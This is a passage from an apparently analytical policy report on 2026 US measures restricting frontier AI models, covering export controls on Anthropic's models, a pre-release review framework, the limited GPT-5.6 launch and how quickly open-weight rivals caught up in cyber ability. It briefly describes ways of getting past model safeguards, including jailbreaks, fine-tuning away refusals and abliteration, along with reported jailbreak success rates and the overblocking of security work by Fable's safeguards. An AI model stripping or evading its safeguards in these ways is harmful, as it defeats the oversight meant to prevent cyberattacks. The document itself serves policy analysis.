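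Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists broader commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is not neutral, but its criticism concerns what the letter omits and seems fair.

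### The two legal provisions

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation. The Commerce Department had often used them to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said that using a letter was not new, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

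The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind those regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

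The first provision is an odd basis for a worldwide ban, because concern about China or Russia does not explain why a programmer in Canada should need a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown does accept in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

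The second provision raises a procedural problem. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and notified the public (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They said the Act requires both steps before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler later said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be correct, but it does not show that Commerce followed the Act's separate process for emerging technology.

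### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if the government has the authority to control an AI model, a licence requirement applies only when someone exports it. Exporting includes sending or taking an item out of the country. It also includes a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person might receive an AI model's weights, use of the model, or its answers, and the legal argument differs for each.

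Export control law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. If the government controls a model, letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work directly with its weights is probably a release. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest where it restricted Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 had explicitly controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

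Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights. BIS considered similar arrangements for ordinary software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It concluded that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. For example, when an engineer in Canada uses an American company's online design program, the company is providing a service, because the engineer gets a finished drawing but no copy of the program.

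A 2016 BIS rule supports the same view. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under this rule, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to technology, because such access does not reveal how the technology works. A user chatting with Fable does not see its weights or design.

The government's best reply is that access to a model could slowly transfer the technology if a rival can copy part of the model's ability by training on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this danger, because it has accused foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

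The Harvard essay responds that answering a question should not count as a release just because distillation is possible, and it draws a comparison with ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which it can run but people can hardly read. With a lot of effort, a skilled engineer can work back from the object code to something like the source. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so handing it over is not a release even though it can be reverse engineered.

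The comparison is imperfect because large-scale distillation is already happening and copies what makes the model valuable. But this would at most justify treating mass querying for distillation as a release, not requiring a licence for every foreigner who uses Fable for routine tasks such as checking a spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein also considers another theory, that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model writes part of an attack tool for a foreign user, the user clearly receives that information. This theory avoids the argument about release, but Lutnick named the models in his letter, not particular kinds of answer, and most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with attacks. To use this theory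 to defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not be relied on to block the answers that contain controlled technology. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards were that reliable.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict use through a chatbot or an API (a connection for other programs), according to Gizmodo. If that is right, Anthropic shut down more than the law required. Its caution is understandable, since it risked criminal penalties and was responding on a Friday night.

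Sanctions law would not have solved the problem either, although American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers, and the Commerce Department's export powers come from a different statute.

On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about access. The order contradicted the department's published guidance, and the letter did not explain the change.

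### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had developers working in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has therefore tested the government's reading of the law, and the department could use it again.

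Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer authority by extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled items over a network. The House passed the bill on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill, and was still awaiting Senate action at the end of June.

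Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that the department lacks this power, since Congress would have little need to grant a power the department already had. This inference is reasonable but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a disputed power. The bill also covers remote use only of items already subject to export controls, so the department would still have to establish that a particular AI model is such an item.

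### An emergency power and its cost to defenders

There is a good case for giving the government some power of this kind. If someone published a jailbreak that unlocked everything Fable can do, a new regulation might take months, whereas the models were offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. A hosted model can also be restored the next day if the alarm proves false, so a mistake need not do much harm.

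Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Shortly before the order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

The June order was fast but had almost none of these protections. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Lutnick did not say what test the company could meet to have the controls lifted, and nobody outside the government knew whether it had judged rival models by the same standard. Without these protections, a pause that might have lasted a day or two lasted more than two weeks.

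Security professionals objected within days. Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signatories included Bruce Schneier, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency (Fortune, 2026). The signatories argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

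They also argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed the government. This is in tension with their previous argument, because defenders could use those other models too. Losing Fable probably did little harm to security work in particular. Its safeguards blocked so much of that work that security people were joking about them on launch day, as the signatories themselves wrote. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask it to find all the security bugs.

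Losing Mythos 5 mattered more, since Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find flaws in software that many other people rely on. But the partners had had access to Mythos 5 for only three days, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. A partner that still had Mythos Preview could continue this work with the less capable model. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, identified another problem in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Security teams often include foreign staff, so a ban by nationality can split a team and slow its patching even if the company is American.

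Much of this harm was avoidable. The administration had already approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos when it wrote the first letter, so it could have exempted them and their foreign staff on 12 June, as it did for a list of American organisations two weeks later. It could also have limited the order to the countries named in the military intelligence provision, although Anthropic already barred use from China. For future cases, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models concern the government.

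The order may also have changed how companies behave. Axios reports that cyber experts warned that developers afraid of punishment might be tempted to remove abilities that defenders already rely on. A cyber lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government thought developers would have less reason to let the government test their models. Amazon's experience could also discourage companies from reporting jailbreaks, if a report can shut down a product that their own customers use.

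The pressure led Anthropic to cooperate more with government testing, and Kessler seemed to expect the same from other companies. Asked in July what would make the next company follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's executive order of 2 June, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

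## The US pre-release framework and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and developers need no licence. But on 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that American companies now needed permission to release their best models, despite the order's wording.

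### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

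Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that handed over a model on 1 March, for example, could give it to those partners by 31 March. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. A draft had allowed up to 90 days for review, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive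 Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives had argued that this would slow their releases.

Trump also told the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, check the findings and decide which patches to distribute first. Project Glasswing had struggled with this kind of work. Another provision directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

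Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials may do under that section. It does not affect their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls those controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. They probably did not contradict it legally, but that distinction would matter little to a developer deciding whether to volunteer.

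The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

### GPT-5.6 as the first test

GPT-5.6 was ready to launch before the US government had completed its pre-release framework. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

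OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which doesn't imply that it needed permission. Approval was probably required, since Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI itself said the government had to clear customers first.

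The evidence on the model's abilities offered some support to both sides. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to look closely at a similarly skilled model that was about to become available to everyone. But Sol stayed below the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's risk framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also said it had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

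The restriction also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public, so withholding Terra probably denied attackers little.

The Commerce Department approved a broad launch on 7 July after more testing and meetings, according to an Axios report that Reuters could not verify (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI released all three versions on 9 July. Altman told CNBC that there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune, 2026).

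The limited preview lasted 13 days, a very short head start for defenders. Open-source maintainers take about two weeks to patch a serious flaw, so a partner that found one on the first day might still have been waiting for the patch on the last. The preview makes more sense as extra time to test the safeguards. That may have been worthwhile, but there is no public account of what the government tested and what OpenAI changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the model was safer on 9 July than on 26 June.

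The process also differed from the one in the order. The classified benchmark was not due until August, and the reported approval came from the Commerce Department, which section 3 mentions only as one of several offices to consult. The department had, however, just shown that it could take a company's models offline. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, and that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process.

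### A framework that the public cannot read

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The officials do not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

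Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, the company would lose some use of its best model for a month. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch. Several officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

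The framework does not cover open-weight models, and it explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption may not last, because officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. For now, an American developer could publish the weights of a highly capable model without the review that the government wants for a hosted model, even though the developer could shut down a hosted model but can never recall published weights.

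Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. It narrowed its request in September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the two sides reached an agreement that month. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages.

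The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents such as advice and drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that filed its own request, argues that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". His argument works well against the exemption for internal documents, particularly since officials had already gone through the framework with companies, but it does not address the claim that the contents are classified.

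The public has lost another source of information. Officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

This secrecy makes later launches hard to interpret. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index of AI models while only selected users could try it, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This limited release resembles the GPT-5.6 preview, but there is no firm evidence that the government asked for it. Developers have their own reasons to start small, including safety testing and a shortage of computing power, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview almost two months before the order existed.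 The reason for the GPT-5.6 preview is public only because people talked to reporters and OpenAI then confirmed it.

### Whether this is licensing

Under a licensing system, a company normally needs permission before it acts, and the government can punish it for acting without permission. The order contains neither the requirement nor the penalty. The liberal Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic supplied the threat of punishment, and that OpenAI, which accepted limits on its own launch two weeks later, must have noticed. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

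There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company gave a commercial reason for agreeing. But it may also have felt pressure, because one of the departments involved had just forced a competitor's models offline. I think "licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. I'm less sure it still describes the system after August, because outsiders don't know what happens to a developer that declines a review.

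Just Security counters that the president could not create mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. This is less reassuring about informal pressure than about a formal licence, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge and has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will review its next model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out in June that companies could come to feel obliged to accept review periods and trusted partners, even though the order disclaims any such requirement. It also described putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products as significant.

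The administration's defenders have justified the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework will keep changing. The security argument is strong for the benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. The argument is much weaker for the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepts that officials may need to classify the tests but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing who decides and by when. The prospect of change does not justify secrecy either, since agencies can publish new versions.

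Flexibility is a better argument, because new models arrive every few weeks and a formal regulation could take longer to write than a capability threshold stays relevant. Talks with OpenAI settled the GPT-5.6 launch in under two weeks. However, private talks favour companies that already have officials' attention. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers may be exempt today but could come under the framework later without having seen it.

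Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has alleged that this has happened, but a secret list of partners would make it impossible to check. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

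Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could also slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. A 13-day preview is unlikely to have much of either effect, but a review with no fixed end might, because customers cannot plan around it.

Time limits would probably help developers more than a right of appeal. A court would rarely decide a case within two weeks, so a developer facing a short delay is better protected by a deadline after which it may release the model unless the government gives written reasons to stop it. An appeal matters when the government refuses permission altogether or restricts a model for months. The judge would then need to see the classified test results, and the company would need to know at least which ability or safeguard was at issue.

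### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). This would be a considerable change, because the NSA's director now makes the central decision based on a classified test.

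The Center for American Progress names the AI Kill Switch Act as another early attempt to address these problems. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the president. Those protections would apply whichever law the president relied on, closing the gap left by the order's no-licensing clause.

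Both bills were new in August. They will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to introduce them again. The same is true of the Remote Access Security Act, which would not settle how the government reviews models before release even if it passed.

### Restricting discoveries in cryptography

In early December the government turned its attention from model releases to what companies were discovering with their models. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

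The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

These findings are separate from four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Outside experts could examine those papers at once. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the new attack did not break the US standards, though it expected the attack to improve. Nobody outside the restricted group can similarly assess the unpublished weaknesses.

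The case for secrecy is still stronger here than with most software flaws. A maintainer can often fix a faulty program in days, but a weakness in a widely used encryption method affects every product that relies on it, and replacing the method can take years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once the weakness becomes known. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret. That is a reason to involve someone else in deciding how long the secrecy lasts.

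The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, a pause by two American companies would mainly delay the people designing replacement encryption. Keeping the details private for a while could still help if the owners of vulnerable systems use the time to change their encryption. US officials urged them that week to change it faster but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

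## Open-weight and rival models: how long a restriction keeps its effect

The restrictions described so far apply to models that American companies host themselves. Restricting a model stops working once attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. This year the main alternative source has been China, where many developers publish their models' weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems in June. American export controls cannot reach this supply, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out, and the US review framework exempts open-weight models.

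On the evidence so far, a restriction on a new model keeps attackers from an equal one for roughly four to seven months.

### Forecasts and the record

In January Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said China was about six months behind the United States in advanced AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

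The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to find the closed model whose test scores an open-weight model matches, then count the months between their releases. In July, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and it has since repeated the comparison with a newer model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many cyber benchmarks.

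| Open-weight model | Level it matched | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
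| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI's newer simulated networks | About 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It warned in July that the narrower gap did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, completed the 32-step network attack The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. But CAISI, which tested the model jointly with AISI, found that it never reached the top level on ExploitBench. The best American models reached that level for about half of the vulnerabilities.

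The Chinese company Z.ai made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model public in 2026. A month later, in late September, Anthropic researchers concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). By that judgement, Mythos Preview's head start lasted less than five months, and the first open-weight rival appeared within three months of Anthropic's forecast, rather than the six Anthropic had predicted.

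Barry's estimate is hard to reconcile with this, because Mythos Preview did not exist six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release. The two assessments probably differ because Anthropic's researchers tested whether a model could build a complete exploit on its own, while Barry compared scores across many tests. A model can build a complete exploit and still be much less reliable than Mythos Preview.

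The evidence is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Martin reports that it completed the attack on Doing Life, a small simulated company network, in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. The samples are small and neither network had human defenders, but the results are enough to conclude that the two models are close. The German Marshall Fund had written only months earlier that Chinese models were unlikely to reach Mythos 5's level in the near term.

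The first arrival therefore came sooner than Anthropic forecast. The forecast could still be about right for "many" companies, since only a few have clearly reached this level. Closed models have also improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in every completed run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

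Closed rivals arrived sooner than open ones, but Epoch AI found two reasons to doubt that the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, equalled Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several tests were so nearly solved that they could not distinguish between two strong models. In CAISI's tests on the harder ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. An attacker also had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards to use its cyber abilities, so a closed rival shortens a head start less than an open one with the same scores.

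### Recognising a flaw, exploiting it and finding a new one

The lag varies too much between skills for a single figure to describe it well. The security company AISLE reported in the spring that even small open models, when given the relevant code, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview therefore never had a head start in this skill, but being given the relevant code removes most of the work of finding a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which one is flawed, and a model always flags the flawed one but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The model would pass a test on the flawed function alone, but would produce about 500 false alarms when run on the whole program.

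Most of the benchmarks cited in news coverage also tell the model where to look. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CyberGym gives a model the description of an old vulnerability and asks for an input that makes the program crash. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially solved it. ExploitBench is harder because it rewards working exploits as well as crashes, but it also gives the model a known vulnerability and the patch that fixes it. High scores on either test are evidence that a model can exploit known flaws, but little evidence that it can find new ones.

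Models differ most in exploitation. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), well under half of Mythos Preview's score. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the next version, that the newer model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If that holds for ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score higher than GPT-5.5 and close to Mythos Preview.

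There is no good public benchmark for finding new flaws, and the evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead is weak. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations had also started spending much more on searching. In curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

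Attackers can do a lot of damage without finding new vulnerabilities, because published fixes reveal existing ones. Firefox is open-source, so a fix can appear in its public code before users receive the update that contains it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that Epoch AI's researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let an attacker copy files from the user's computer, though attackers still have to get people to visit the site.

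### Removing the safeguards

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a few techniques can undo them. One is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it helps. The difference is often a fairly simple pattern, which an engineer can subtract from the weights while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. Both techniques cost far less than training the original model.

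Users often don't need to remove a model's safeguards to get its help with cyber tasks. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with openly malicious purposes, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it with no stated bad intent. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks set by the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the testers got round this by asking again. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

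Z.ai took more precautions than most developers. It withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work (Baptista and Chen, for Reuters). Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to publish an unflattering result. But the exact percentage matters little for a downloaded model, because its user can remove the screening altogether.

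The two-week delay gave defenders very little time for repairs. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. A stricter licence would not stop people who ignore licence terms.

The remaining constraint is hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, the format CAISI used for GLM-5.2, they take up 320 gigabytes, more than two of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips can hold. Few criminals own machines that large, so most will rent them or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could screen requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. This would inconvenience casual attackers, but it would not affect those who rent bare machines and install the model themselves, or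 a state with its own data centre.

### Distillation

In distillation, a laboratory sends many tasks to a rival's model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. The most valuable answers are long ones in which the teacher plans, uses tools, makes a mistake and corrects it, because these show the student how to work through a problem. The laboratory saves the expense of discovering good solutions itself, but it doesn't obtain the teacher's weights, and the student learns only from the kinds of task the laboratory sent.

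Anthropic said in February that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that people at DeepSeek had been reaching its models through disguised third-party connections. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot check how they traced the traffic. If Anthropic's figures are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might make, so limits on individual accounts would hardly have slowed the collection.

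Those campaigns predate Mythos Preview. Partner-only access makes a model much harder to distil, since a laboratory would have to query it through a partner. Fable is easier to reach, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling it. The article suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is oddly weak at exploits despite its strong general results. Fable's fallback makes that plausible, because a laboratory that asked Fable for exploits would mostly have received, and so copied, answers from the weaker Opus 4.8.

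The White House argued similarly in an April memorandum that distilled models don't match the original's full performance, though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer reliably true, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

GLM-5.3 is a more important case because of how Z.ai built it. It shares a base model with GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from later training. According to Axios, that training included letting the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A computer can easily check whether an attack caused a crash or stole a password, so a model can improve at hacking by trial and error, without learning from another model's answers. Z.ai has not published enough to rule out that it also trained GLM-5.3 on a rival's answers, a method called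 distillation. But if practice alone can double a model's exploitation scores in about two months, stopping distillation would lengthen the head start by less than American officials hope.

Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones in general ability across all subjects by an average of four months this year, less than the lag Barry measured in cyber. A developer with a generally strong model may only need to train it further on hacking to close the remaining gap in cyber.

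### Theft of the weights

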